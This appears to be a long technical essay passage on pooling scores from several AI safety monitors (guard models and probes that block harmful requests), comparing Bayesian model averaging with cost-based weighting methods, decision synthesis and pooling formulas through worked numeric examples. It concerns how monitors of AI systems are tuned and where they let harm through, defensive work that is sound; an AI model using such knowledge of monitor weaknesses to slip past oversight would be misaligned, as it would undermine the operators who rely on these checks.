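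A difference of 0.038 nats per patient adds up to 38 nats over 1,000 patients, so BMA would have given that model practically no weight. Yet the model was the best of the four for the decision that doctors have to make.

A second case comes from *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), which examined daily forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. A Korean forecast had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log loss was infinite because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. The Dublin forecast led to better decisions at thresholds up to about 0.3, and the Korean one at thresholds above 0.5. BMA would have given the Korean forecast zero weight, which would have been a mistake for anyone who acts only when a flare is more likely than not. The economist Reinhard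 Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable for a scoring rule to penalize a zero probability so severely.

These forecasts of disease and solar flares show that the reversal can occur without contrived data, but they do not establish how often it occurs among safety monitors.

### Pooling the two monitors

So far the operator has ended up with one monitor or the other. Suppose the operator instead averages the scores of A and B, with a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B. Suppose also that the monitors' errors are independent given the label, so that a harmful request that A misses is no more likely than any other harmful request to escape B. The 10,000 requests then divide into four groups, with these expected numbers:

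| Flagged by | Harmful | Benign | True probability of harm | Pooled score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.6 | 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.525 |
| A only | 5.4 | 5.7 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| B only | 41.4 | 509.7 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 4.6 | 9,384.3 | 0.0005 | 0.0028 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 0.05, the system blocks the first three groups, so it blocks whatever either monitor flags. It makes about 516 false blocks and 4.6 misses, for a total cost of about 603. Given the true probabilities in the table, no other rule based on these two monitors could have a lower cost.

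The weights do not have to be equal. A request flagged only by A stays above the threshold as long as

0.9w + 0.0011(1 − w) ≥ 0.05,

which is true for any w above about 0.055. A request flagged only by B stays above it as long as

0.0046w + 0.15(1 − w) ≥ 0.05,

which is true for any w below about 0.688. Every weight in between leads to the same decisions and the same cost of 603. If w is higher, the system blocks only what A flags and the cost jumps to 880. If w is lower, it blocks only what B flags and the cost is 700.

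The extra cost in this example therefore comes from BMA's weights collapsing onto one monitor. Choosing the single monitor with the lower decision cost would reduce the cost by 180 units compared with BMA. Giving the two monitors equal weights would reduce it by 277 units, even though the costs aren't used to set those weights. Stacking on log loss gives A a weight of about 0.63, which is within the safe range but near its upper end. Weights based on fit can therefore work well here if the weighting method keeps both monitors.

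BMA leaves the range early, when A's lead reaches 0.79 nats and its weight passes 0.688. At the average rate in this example, that takes about 400 labelled requests. Only four of those would be harmful, so chance could easily move the weights in the other direction.

Pooling's advantage depends little on the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. The pooled scores depend only on the two monitors' outputs, so the system still blocks whatever either one flags. Depending on how the flags overlap, it makes between 510 and 516 false blocks and at most 10 misses, for a cost between 510 and 706, compared with 880 for A alone. In the worst cases, however, pooling is no better than B alone and can be slightly worse.

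### When better fit leads to over-blocking

In the first example, BMA's choice let too much harm through, but its choice can also block too much. Suppose B's developers improve it to make B2, which catches the same 90 harmful requests but flags only 450 requests. Those 450 get a score of 0.2, which is again calibrated, and 10 harmful requests remain among the other 9,550. B2's total log loss is 303.8, compared with 312.7 for A, so BMA now favours B2 by about 7,200 to 1.

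If an operator considers a miss as bad as five false blocks, the threshold is 1/6. B2's high score of 0.2 is above that, so the system blocks all 450 flagged requests.

| Scores used | Cost if a miss equals 5 false blocks | Cost if a miss equals 19 false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 236 | 880 |
| B2 alone (in effect, BMA) | 410 | 550 |
| Average of A and B2 with equal weights | 236 | 453 |

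The system blocks 360 benign requests with B2 and 6 with A. B2 catches 36 more harmful requests than A, but it makes almost 10 more false blocks for each one, and this operator would accept no more than five. An operator who would accept 19 should prefer B2, which also fits better than A.

Blocking at a score of 0.2 would be the right decision if the operator had only B2, but this operator also has A. If the errors are independent, only about 10% of the requests that B2 flags and A doesn't are harmful, which is below the threshold of 1/6. BMA discards that information by reducing A's weight to almost nothing. The equal-weight average gives these requests a score of 0.102 and allows them. It blocks the few requests that only A flags, so its decisions are the same as A's.

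At the lower threshold of 0.05, a score of 0.102 is high enough to block, and the average again has the lowest cost of the three. When the cost ratio changes from 5 to 19, the operator can keep the same weights and just lower the threshold. Stacking, which here gives A a weight of about 0.61, leads to the same decisions as equal weights in both cases. But stacking doesn't always avoid the problem. In Grünwald and Langford's example with three classifiers, it kept all three and did worse than any one of them.

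### When one monitor is better at every threshold

Fit and cost do not conflict if one monitor's decision cost is at or below the other's at every threshold. All the weights in the integral are positive, so the monitor with the lower decision cost also has the lower log loss, the lower Brier score and the better value of any other proper scoring rule. Choosing by fit therefore gives the right monitor for any operator's cost ratio.

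A plot that Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram shows whether this is the case. It plots decision cost against the threshold, with a curve for each forecast. Only a limited number of thresholds need checking, because the difference between two curves is a straight line between neighbouring scores. The solar flare forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration was better than the Korean one at every threshold. The curves of A and B cross once, at a threshold of 1/15, where a miss is as bad as 14 false blocks.

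One calibrated monitor is better than another at every threshold if and only if its scores are more spread out, as Krüger and Ziegel (2018) proved for calibrated forecasts in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*. "More spread out" means that the average of every convex function over its scores is at least as large as the average over the other monitor's scores. A larger variance does not guarantee this.

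When each monitor gives only two scores, for one to be better at every threshold, its high score must be at least as high as the other's and its low score at least as low. A has the higher high score (0.9 against 0.15), but B has the lower low score (0.0011 against 0.0046), so neither is better at every threshold. To be better, A would have to flag about 100 requests at 0.9, 90 of them harmful. It would then catch as many harmful requests as B, with 10 false blocks instead of 510.

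Many operators already have ROC curves for their monitors, and these can serve the same purpose. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as their cost curves do. If the ROC curves of two calibrated monitors cross, each monitor is the better choice at some cost ratios.

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that an ideal forecast that uses everything another ideal forecast uses, and more, is at least as good at every threshold. So if one monitor reads the prompt and the reply, another reads only the prompt, and each gives the true probability of harm given what it has read, the first is at least as good for every operator. Krüger and Ziegel show that the better forecast doesn't have to include everything the other one uses. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities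 of the same kind, and a forecaster who knows two of them beats one who knows only one of the others, at every threshold.

Real monitors rarely meet these conditions. A probe reads activations and a guard model reads text, so each lacks some of the other's information, and both make errors in using what they have. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) illustrates the effect of such errors with a simulation that compares an ideal forecast with others that distort the same information or add noise to it. The ideal forecast is at least as good as the rest at every threshold, but the ranking of the flawed ones depends on the threshold. At thresholds near 20%, the noisy forecast does better than two distorted ones.

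More labels do not help with this. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. In the example of A and B, a larger validation set with the same proportions would only make BMA put more weight on A.

### When the pooled probability is correct

The conflict also disappears if the pooled score is the true probability of harm given all the monitors' scores. This pooled score has the lowest expected log loss, and blocking when it is at least F / (F + M) gives the lowest cost achievable with the monitors' scores, whatever F and M are. An operator who found this pooled score by fit would gain nothing from decision weights.

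When both monitors flag a request, the true probability that it is harmful is 0.994. Averaging A and B cannot produce this score, because an average is never higher than its larger input, here 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.525. This is a serious error under log loss, because it adds 0.64 nats of loss for each of 48.6 harmful requests, compared with using the true probability.

The system blocks the request whether the score is 0.525 or 0.994, since both are above 0.05, so the difference doesn't matter to the operator. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the general point that a model can support the best decisions at one threshold even if it is miscalibrated everywhere else. Its scores only have to be on the correct side of that threshold. The equal-weight average of A and B meets this condition at 0.05 in all four groups.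 At a threshold of 0.6 it would fail, because it gives some almost certainly harmful requests a score of only 0.525 and would allow them.

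## Methods that weight monitors by decision loss

The equal-weight average of A and B gives poor probabilities of harm but the right decisions at a threshold of 0.05. An operator who has settled on a threshold could therefore choose the weights by the loss from the resulting decisions rather than by the accuracy of the probabilities. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for economic forecasting and image recognition.

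### Gibbs weights

The smallest change to BMA keeps its formula and replaces the log loss. A monitor's Gibbs weight is

weight ∝ prior weight × exp(−η × total cost).

A monitor's total cost is F for each false block plus M for each miss that it would have caused on the labelled inputs if it had run alone. The operator supplies the labels, the scores, the two costs and a positive number η (eta), which sets how strongly cost affects the weights. The resulting weights add up to 1, and the operator uses them to average the monitors' scores as before. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability of a state from its energy.

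Statisticians call this a general Bayesian update. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is log loss and η is 1. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier, 2020) traces the idea to work from 2006 and credits Bissiri, Holmes and Walker with making it prominent ten years later. As with Bayes' rule, an operator who updates on January's labels and then on February's gets the same weights as one who uses both months at once, because the exponentials multiply.

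The formula also solves an optimisation problem, which shows what η does. Gibbs weights are the weights v that minimise

Σ vₖ × costₖ + (1/η) × Σ vₖ ln(vₖ / priorₖ).

The first sum is the weighted average of the monitors' losses. The second is the KL divergence of the weights from the prior weights, which penalizes moving away from the prior. When η is small, this penalty keeps the weights near the prior, but as η grows, the penalty weakens and the weight shifts to the monitor with the lowest loss.

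In the example of A and B, a miss is as bad as 19 false blocks, and the monitors' total costs over 10,000 requests are 880 and 700. With equal priors and costs in units of one false block, the weights depend on η as follows:

| η | Weight on A | Weight on B | Cost of the pooled decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 603 |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 603 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 603 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 700 |
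| 1 | practically 0 | practically 1 | 700 |

Above about 0.016, A's weight is too low for its flags to affect the decision, so the system blocks only what B flags. The weights collapse onto one monitor, as with BMA, but here it is the monitor with the lower decision loss.

More labels make the collapse worse for any fixed η. At η = 0.01, the odds in B's favour are 6 to 1 after 10,000 requests and about 66 million to 1 after 100,000 similar ones. The underlying weakness is that Gibbs weights, like BMA weights, are based on how each monitor performs on its own. A has a higher total loss than B when each runs alone, but A catches harmful requests that B misses, and its total loss does not reflect that.

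Gibbs weights also change with the cost ratio. A large η puts all the weight on A rather than the improved monitor B2 if a miss is as bad as five false blocks, but puts it all on B2 if a miss is as bad as nineteen. The switch happens at a ratio of about 9.8.

### How to choose η

Doubling both F and M leaves the best threshold unchanged, but with equal priors it squares the ratio of two monitors' Gibbs weights unless the operator also halves η. So η has no natural value when the loss is a cost.

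Loaiza-Maya and colleagues list several proposals by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker for choosing η. One gives η its own prior. Another balances the expected loss from the data against that from the prior, and a third chooses η so that the resulting uncertainty intervals contain the truth at their stated rate. For a score on a different scale from log loss, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues set η to the expected total log score under the ordinary posterior divided by the expected total of the new score. For A and B, this rule gives 312.7/880, or about 0.36. B then leads by 64 nats, so A's weight is practically zero.

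In later work, *Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction*, Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2021) report that the scale η has little effect on predictive accuracy in reasonably large samples, and they set it to 1 throughout. This suits their problem, which is estimating the parameters of a forecasting model, because any sensible scale leads to the best parameter values with enough data. When an operator weights finished monitors, the same process eventually puts all the weight on a single monitor, and η determines how soon. The operator can instead try several values of η and compare the loss from the pooled decisions on labelled inputs not used to set the weights.

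A better solution, which Minka proposed for BMA, is to change the hypotheses. The operator puts the prior on the weight w that A gets in the average, and scores each possible w by the cost of the pooled decisions. With a uniform prior and η at 0.1, practically all the posterior probability falls between 0.055 and 0.688. Every w in that range has the same cost, 603, so the posterior stays uniform there, with a mean of about 0.37. More labels then lead to the best combination instead of the best single monitor.

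### Focused Bayesian prediction

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues tested this kind of update on forecasts. Their method, focused Bayesian prediction, replaces the likelihood with the measure of accuracy the user cares about. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the candidate that does best on that measure, even if all the candidates are wrong.

They simulated 2,500 daily returns on a financial asset and forecast each of the last 2,000 from the days before it. In one test the forecasts came from a simple volatility model with normally distributed errors, which did not match the skewed data. In another they came from a mixture of two more realistic models. The researchers updated each by likelihood and then again by a score that rewards accuracy about the largest tenth of returns and ignores detail elsewhere. Higher scores are better:

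| Forecasts | Upper-tail score, likelihood update | Upper-tail score, focused update | Log score, likelihood update | Log score, focused update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple volatility model | −0.2745 | −0.2397 | −1.3605 | −3.0067 |
| Mixture of two models | −0.2447 | −0.2406 | −1.2901 | −1.2902 |

With the simple model, focusing clearly improved the forecasts of large returns but made the other forecasts much worse. Focusing also helped the same model set a threshold on real data. The threshold was the level that the US dollar index's daily return should exceed on 10% of days. Returns exceeded it on 8.5% of days after the likelihood update and on 10.0% after the focused update.

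The mixture is the closer parallel to pooling monitors, because its two component models were already finished and only the weight between them had to be estimated. Its upper-tail gain was 0.004, about an eighth of the simple model's. On real returns for the dollar index and the S&P 500, the same kind of mixture gained 0.001 in the upper tail and lost slightly less than that in the lower tail. Focusing seems to make little difference when the components are reasonable and only the weight has to be learned. However, an upper-tail score is a smooth measure of forecasts, while the loss from block-or-allow decisions can jump when a weight changes slightly.

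### Exponential weighting in online learning

Gibbs weights also appear in online learning, where a system adapts one case at a time. After each labelled request, the system multiplies every monitor's weight by exp(−η × loss of that monitor's decision) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Over n requests, each monitor's factors multiply to exp(−η × total loss), so its rescaled weight is the Gibbs weight. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, the procedure is BMA. AEGIS, Nvidia's ensemble of guard models, uses an online method from this family.

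What online learning adds is a guarantee that does not require any monitor to be right or the traffic to stay the same. Suppose the system follows one monitor on each request, chosen at random with the current weights as probabilities. If there are K monitors with equal starting weights and no decision costs more than L, the system's expected total cost exceeds that of the best single monitor by at most

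ln K / η + η × n × L² / 8.

The bound is smallest when η is √(8 ln K / n) / L. For two monitors, 10,000 requests and a maximum cost of 19, η is 0.0012, which puts 0.44 of the weight on A and 0.56 on B. The pooled decisions cost 603. Because this η shrinks as n grows, the collapse comes much later, after about 1.6 million requests.

The guarantee is weak over 10,000 requests because it allows an excess of about 1,120 units, when B's total cost is only 700. Over a million requests, the allowed excess falls to about 16% of B's cost.

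It also does not cover a system that averages the scores. In Grünwald and Langford's example with three classifiers, a system that follows one at random makes fewer errors than one that averages all three. BMA justifies averaging because each weight is the probability that a monitor is right. Gibbs weights are not such probabilities, so an operator who uses them to average scores has to check that the average makes good decisions.

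### Searching for the weights directly

An operator can instead look for the weights whose pooled decisions cost least. The input is again a set of labelled requests with every monitor's scores, plus F and M. If t is the threshold and the pooled score is the weighted average, the search minimises

F × (benign inputs with a pooled score of at least t) + M × (harmful inputs with a pooled score below t).

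Direct search produces a single set of weights. It needs no prior or η, and it scores the monitors' weighted combination rather than each monitor separately. It minimizes decision cost in the same way that stacking minimizes log loss. In Grünwald and Langford's example, direct search finds that putting more than half the weight on one classifier reduces the error rate from a half to a third, a solution that stacking on log loss misses.

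Some operators have a cap on the false-block rate instead of a cost ratio. They search for the combination of weights and threshold that misses the fewest harmful inputs within the cap. Suppose A and B make independent errors and the cap is 1%, which allows 99 false blocks among the 9,900 benign requests. The best option is then to block everything A flags, which gives 6 false blocks and 46 misses. This requires a weight of more than about 0.14 on A, so that requests flagged only by A rank above those flagged only by B. Blocking everything either monitor flags would reduce expected misses to 4.6 but falsely block 5.2% of benign requests, so a 6% cap allows it and a 5% cap does not.

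### Why the search is awkward

Changing a weight slightly usually changes no decisions, because no pooled score crosses the threshold. The cost stays flat until an input's score crosses the threshold, then jumps, as it does for A and B when A's weight passes 0.055 and 0.688. Most training algorithms follow the slope of the objective, and here the slope is zero almost everywhere.

With two monitors, the search is still easy. An input scored a by A and b by B crosses the threshold t when A's weight is (t − b)/(a − b). The operator can compute this weight for every input, sort the results, and check the cost once in each interval between them. The number of regions to check grows very quickly with the number of monitors, but a coarse grid is enough for a handful. Eight monitors with weights in steps of 0.1 have 19,448 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Anthropic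 also tuned the weights in its combination of a probe and a language-model classifier.

Flat stretches also leave the choice of weights undetermined. For example, weights of 0.06 and 0.37 on A both give a decision cost of 603 on these requests. But 0.06 is close to a jump, so a small shift in the scores could push requests flagged only by A below the threshold. An operator can take the middle of the widest flat stretch, or choose the weights with the lowest log loss among those that tie on cost.

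When the search compares neighbouring weights by their actual decision loss, only inputs near the threshold affect the result. There are few such inputs, and perhaps only a few of them are harmful, so the search can easily overfit to noise in the validation set.

### Smooth substitutes

Researchers replace the jump at the threshold with an S-shaped curve to get a usable slope. The cost for a benign input with pooled score s becomes F × σ((s − t)/h) instead of 0 or F, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and h is the width of the curve. For harmful inputs, the cost falls from M to 0 in the same way. This is equivalent to averaging the cost over thresholds scattered randomly around t, with F and M held fixed.

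The width is hard to choose when harm is rare. With equal weights on A and B, the 9,384 benign requests that neither monitor flags have a pooled score of 0.0028, so the system allows them all. With a width of 0.02, each still counts as 0.086 of a false block, and together they add about 810 units to the smoothed cost, more than the true cost of all the system's decisions. Minimising the smoothed cost gives A a weight of about 0.13, which is still in the safe range but well below its middle. A width of 0.005 reduces the 810 units to less than one, but the smoothed cost is then almost as flat as the original.

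Another common substitute multiplies the log loss of every harmful input by M/F, which also shifts the predicted probabilities. If M/F is 19, a model flexible enough to fit the data multiplies the odds of harm by 19, so an input with a true probability of 5% gets a score of 50%. The right threshold for these scores is therefore 0.5. An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.05 applies the weight of 19 twice, and blocks inputs with a true probability of harm as low as about 0.3%, as if a miss were as bad as 361 false blocks.

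### Loss-calibrated inference

The next method applies when the operator builds a statistical model of harm with unknown parameters, such as a neural network that reads the monitors' scores. Bayes' rule gives a posterior distribution for the parameters, but for a large network nobody can compute it exactly. Software therefore approximates it with the closest match in a simple family of distributions, usually the one with the smallest KL divergence. Ordinary methods do not account for which errors in the approximation lead to bad decisions.

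Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, illustrate this with a nuclear reactor. An operator has a few noisy temperature readings and must shut the reactor down if the true temperature is above a critical level. The exact posterior has a large peak in the safe range and a small one in the dangerous range. Since a meltdown is so much worse than an unnecessary shutdown, the small peak justifies a shutdown. A bell curve fitted in the usual way covers only the large peak, and an operator relying on it would keep the reactor running.

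Loss-calibrated inference approximates a different target:

target ∝ posterior × expected utility of the decisions.

Utility is the benefit of a decision, so a high cost means a low utility. A loss-calibrated method takes the usual data and prior, plus a table of the utility of each decision under each outcome. It returns an approximate posterior that is more accurate where the decision depends on it. In the reactor example, the version Morais and Pillow introduce stretches the bell curve to include the dangerous peak, which changes the decision to a shutdown. An older loss-calibrated method still gets the decision wrong.

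Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the idea on street scenes. Their network labelled every pixel of an image as road, tree, car, pedestrian and so on, after training on 367 images. They set the utilities so that correctly identifying cars, cyclists and pedestrians mattered more than identifying trees or sky. They also trained a network with a weighted log loss, like the one described above. On 233 test images, the average utilities were:

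| Training method | Choosing the most probable label | Choosing the label with the highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Weighted log loss | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Combining loss-calibrated training with the use of utilities in the final decision gave the best result, but most of the improvement came from the utilities. Using them only in the final decision raised the standard network's score from 0.619 to 0.676, and loss calibration added another 0.009. The weighted log loss also did well here. But in a separate test on handwritten digits, in which Cobb and colleagues had randomised half of the training labels, it gave a lower utility than the standard network because it overfitted to the wrong labels.

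Morais and Pillow ran a test closer to a safety gate, with two possible actions and unequal costs. They simulated data sets with 15 training points each and measured the shortfall from the best possible decisions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (always the wrong choice). When a miss was 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the shortfall was 0.0014 for the ordinary version of their method and 0.0018 for the calibrated one. Calibration helped slightly at some milder cost ratios, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Variational inference, a standard alternative, had a shortfall of 0.085 at the same 20-to-1 ratio, with or without calibration, so choosing a better approximation mattered far more than calibrating. Morais and Pillow describe the gains in earlier studies as "situational, modest".

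Another weakness of the method is that the utilities must be positive, so the operator has to subtract each cost from some constant. Cobb and colleagues, for example, turn diagnostic errors costing between £0 and £100 into utilities between 2 and 0. A larger constant doesn't change which decision is best, but it makes the utilities more alike and weakens the calibration, so the constant has to be tuned, much like η.

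Loss calibration has little approximation error to correct when an operator is weighting a few finished monitors. The operator can compute the BMA weights of eight monitors exactly, and a posterior over combinations of eight monitors is small enough to sample accurately. The method is more useful for training a monitor, whose network may have millions of parameters.

### Bayesian predictive decision synthesis

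All three methods so far use the costs to evaluate decisions on data with known outcomes. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (Tallman and West, 2023) also uses each model's prediction of how well its own next decision will turn out. The method, BPDS, has five steps.

1. Each model predicts the outcome and recommends the decision that is best according to its own prediction.
2. The user gives every model a starting weight, which can come from BMA or from past decisions. A fallback model with deliberately vague predictions also gets some weight, in case all the others are wrong.
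3. The user chooses a score that measures how good a decision turns out to be for each possible outcome.
4. The user sets a target for the expected score, slightly above what the starting mixture expects.
5. Among all joint distributions over models and outcomes that reach the target, the method picks the one closest to the starting mixture in KL divergence.

The solution again has an exponential form. Each model's new weight is

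new weight ∝ starting weight × average of exp(τ × score),

where the average is over the outcomes that the model itself predicts. The target determines τ (tau), which plays the role of η. In each model's prediction, outcomes with high scores also become more probable. The output is the new mixture, from which the user makes the final decision. As Tallman and West (2024), in *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios*, note in a follow-up, setting τ to zero returns the starting mixture.

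One advantage of the target over η is that a user can more easily judge whether a 5% improvement in expected returns is reasonable than whether η should be 0.01 or 0.1.

### Two tests of decision synthesis

The first test in the 2023 paper is a simulation with ten observations. Three regression models predict an outcome from a control setting and up to two other variables. The user wants to bring the outcome close to 1 while keeping the control setting near its current value, also 1. The loss is 100 times the sum of the squared distances from both targets, with the second scaled to be comparable.

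| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| BPDS | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.58 |
| Fallback model alone | 0.61 |
| Best single regression model | 1.14 |
| BMA | 1.21 |

BPDS came close to the lowest possible loss, which was about 0.41. But equal weights achieved 85% of BPDS's improvement over BMA, and even the fallback model alone did much better than BMA.

BMA put about 95% of its weight on the model that contained exactly the right variables, but ten observations were too few to estimate that model's coefficients well, which made the decision worse. Because the right model was among the candidates, BMA should do well on average over many such data sets, and one bad result is weak evidence against it.

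The second test used daily prices of 13 assets, including currencies and stock indices. Tallman and West fitted their models to 2,195 trading days, then simulated investing over the next 325, from January 2009 to March 2010. They combined three volatility models with two target returns to make six candidates. Two candidates that share a volatility model make the same forecasts and differ only in the return they target when investing. BMA weights candidates only by their forecasts, so it always gives the two equal weight. This limits its use for decision-making, and an operator would have the same problem with two monitors that share scores but use different thresholds.

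BPDS ended with higher returns and a better ratio of return to risk than BMA. Much of its visible lead came from betting against the euro during the debt crisis in late 2009. One successful bet in one 15-month period is weak evidence of how the method would perform in general.

Tallman and West also tried weighting the candidates by past scores alone. Each day they raised the previous day's weights to the power 0.95 and multiplied them by the exponential of the latest scores. These are in effect Gibbs weights that discount old results, which stops them from collapsing as data accumulate. The weights did worse than BMA. Tallman and West blame the limits they placed on τ, which kept its values small and so left the weights too similar to favor candidates that had scored well. The result may reflect a badly chosen scale more than a flaw in Gibbs weights, but it does show how much their performance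 depends on the scale.

### What a yes-or-no gate would need

To use BPDS for blocking requests, an operator would treat the outcome as harmful or benign, use each monitor's score as its prediction, and set the decision's score to the negative of its cost. The formulas still work, but they produce effects the operator would not want.

Suppose a false block has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 19. If B scores a request 0.15, it blocks the request with an expected loss of 0.85, because the request is probably benign. If A scores the same request 0.0046, it allows it with an expected loss of 0.09. With equal starting weights, A's weight rises to 0.52 when τ is 0.1 and to 0.68 when τ is 1. A gains weight because its low score makes the expected loss of its decision low, even though it may have missed a harmful request. Tallman and West recognise that their method can favour models with unrealistic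 expectations, and they rely on the starting weights to limit the influence of these models.

Raising the probability of high-scoring outcomes has a similar effect. If a monitor scores a request 0.04 and so allows it, the decision has a high loss if the request turns out to be harmful. With τ at 0.1, the adjustment lowers the monitor's probability of harm from 4% to 0.6%. This optimism may be tolerable for a portfolio when τ is small, but a gate is meant to catch the outcomes that the adjustment makes less probable. An operator would do better to leave the monitors' probabilities unchanged and base the weights on past decisions, which brings the method back to Gibbs weights.

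The fallback model also needs a new definition, because Tallman and West make its predictions vague by widening their spread, and a prediction about a yes-or-no outcome is a single probability with no separate spread to widen. A fallback score of 0.5 with 5% of the weight adds 0.025 to every pooled score, so a system with a threshold of 0.05 starts blocking when the monitors' own average is only about 0.026. Using the prevalence as the fallback score avoids this. Alternatively, the system could send a request to a human reviewer when the monitors disagree in a way that none of them handled well in the past.

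BPDS also gives each of several near-identical models its full weight, as BMA does, unless the user corrects for the similarity in the starting weights. Tallman and West leave a proper treatment of related models to future work.

### Whether costs belong in the weights at all

A Bayesian can object to all of these methods on the grounds that, when the probabilities are right, costs belong only in the threshold. Morais and Pillow note that changing the utilities does not change the exact posterior. On this view, if also putting costs into the weights improves decisions, the probabilities must have been wrong, and the operator should fix the model that produced them.

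The experiments partly support this. In the street-scene test, using utilities only in the final decision achieved 86% of the total improvement. In the forecasting simulation, the focused update lost most of its advantage once the candidate models were more realistic.

Frazier and colleagues accept that the need for loss-based updating arises from a wrong model but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that when the true model is not among the candidates, there is no reason to treat likelihood-based updating as the gold standard, and the user should update on the loss that matters. A review by Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, also presents loss-based forecasting as a response to models that forecasters know to be wrong.

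The disagreement depends on how hard it is to improve the model. With monitors A and B, the better model needs only four probabilities, one for each combination of flags. With eight monitors, there are 256 combinations, and 100 harmful examples are too few to estimate each probability reliably. The operator has to use a simpler formula, such as a weighted average, which will be wrong for some combinations. Cost-based weights can then move the errors to combinations where they do not change a decision.

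Decision weights also depend on one estimate of the costs. If an operator concludes after an incident that misses are twice as bad as it had thought, it has to re-estimate the decision weights and lower the threshold, whereas with fit weights it only has to lower the threshold.

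## How the scores are joined and where the threshold is set

Whether a request is blocked depends on the weights, the formula that combines the scores, and the threshold. For the request that two monitors scored 0.02 and 0.12, equal weights give 0.07 if the operator averages the scores and 0.05 if it averages their log-odds. If 1% of traffic is harmful and the two monitors rely on independent evidence, the correct probability is 0.22. This is higher than either score because both scores are above the 1% base rate, so each monitor adds a separate reason for suspicion. With a threshold of 0.1, the operator would block the request under the formula that assumes independence and allow it under the other two.

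### What each formula assumes

The odds of a score s are s / (1 − s), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the situation in which each common formula gives the correct probability. For scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the results run from 0.55 to 0.86:

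| Formula | Result for 0.3 and 0.8 | Correct when |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.55 | One of two cases applies, nobody knows which, and each score is right for its own case |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.57 | Both scores repeat the same evidence, or both overstate their log-odds twofold |
| Sum of the log-odds | 0.63 | The scores are calibrated, the evidence is independent, and half of all inputs are harmful |
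| The higher score | 0.80 | The scores are for two events, one of which includes the other |
| Chance of at least one | 0.86 | The scores are for two independent events, either of which is enough |

Tammet and colleagues illustrate the average with a claim about Cambridge, which may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, it has a 55% chance of being true. BMA does the same calculation, but the uncertainty is about which monitor is right. A safety system would be in this situation if it had one monitor for hospital staff and another for the general public, and couldn't tell who was asking. The situation is different when two monitors examine the same request from different angles.

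For those, the log-odds should add up, with a correction for prevalence. If o₁ and o₂ are the odds of the two scores and π is the prevalence,

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π.

Each calibrated score already accounts for the prevalence, so multiplying the odds counts it twice, and the last factor corrects for this. The formula requires calibrated scores, the same prevalence for both, and evidence that is independent among harmful inputs and among benign ones. When half of all inputs are harmful, the factor is 1, and two scores of 0.8 combine to 0.94. The factor grows as harm becomes rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is about 1,000, and two scores of 0.1 combine to 0.92. Without the factor, they would combine to 0.01. The true probabilities in the example of monitors A and B also come from this formula.

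Averaging the log-odds suits monitors that exaggerate. Suppose two monitors have independent evidence, each piece justifying odds of 4 to 1, but each monitor reports 16 to 1. At a prevalence of one half, the correct combined odds are 16 to 1, and averaging gives this result because it halves each monitor's log-odds before adding them. More generally, a monitor that overstates its log-odds by a factor of k should have a weight of 1/k in the sum. Tammet and colleagues simulated one source that doubled its log-odds and another that halved them. Weights of 1/2 and 2 recovered the correct probabilities, while the best equal weights lost about a quarter of the sources' predictive value.

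A weight therefore means something different in each formula. The weights in an average of probabilities must add up to 1, because each is the chance that a particular monitor's case is the one that applies. In a sum of log-odds, the weights correct for exaggeration and overlap, and they can add up to any number. An operator who applies BMA weights to log-odds because that scale seems more natural is using weights that were not calculated to make those corrections.

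### What a mismatched formula costs

Tammet and colleagues then simulated 100,000 cases of each situation and applied every formula to all of them. The table shows how much each formula added to the average log loss, in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

| Situation | Average | Average of log-odds | Sum of log-odds | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
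| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Both log-odds doubled | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| Two independent events | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |

With independent evidence, the correct formula beat a coin toss by 0.415 bits per case, so averaging the probabilities lost about a fifth of the information in the two sources. In the first three rows, where both scores are probabilities of the same thing, averaging the log-odds has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a sensible default for an operator who cannot tell which row applies.

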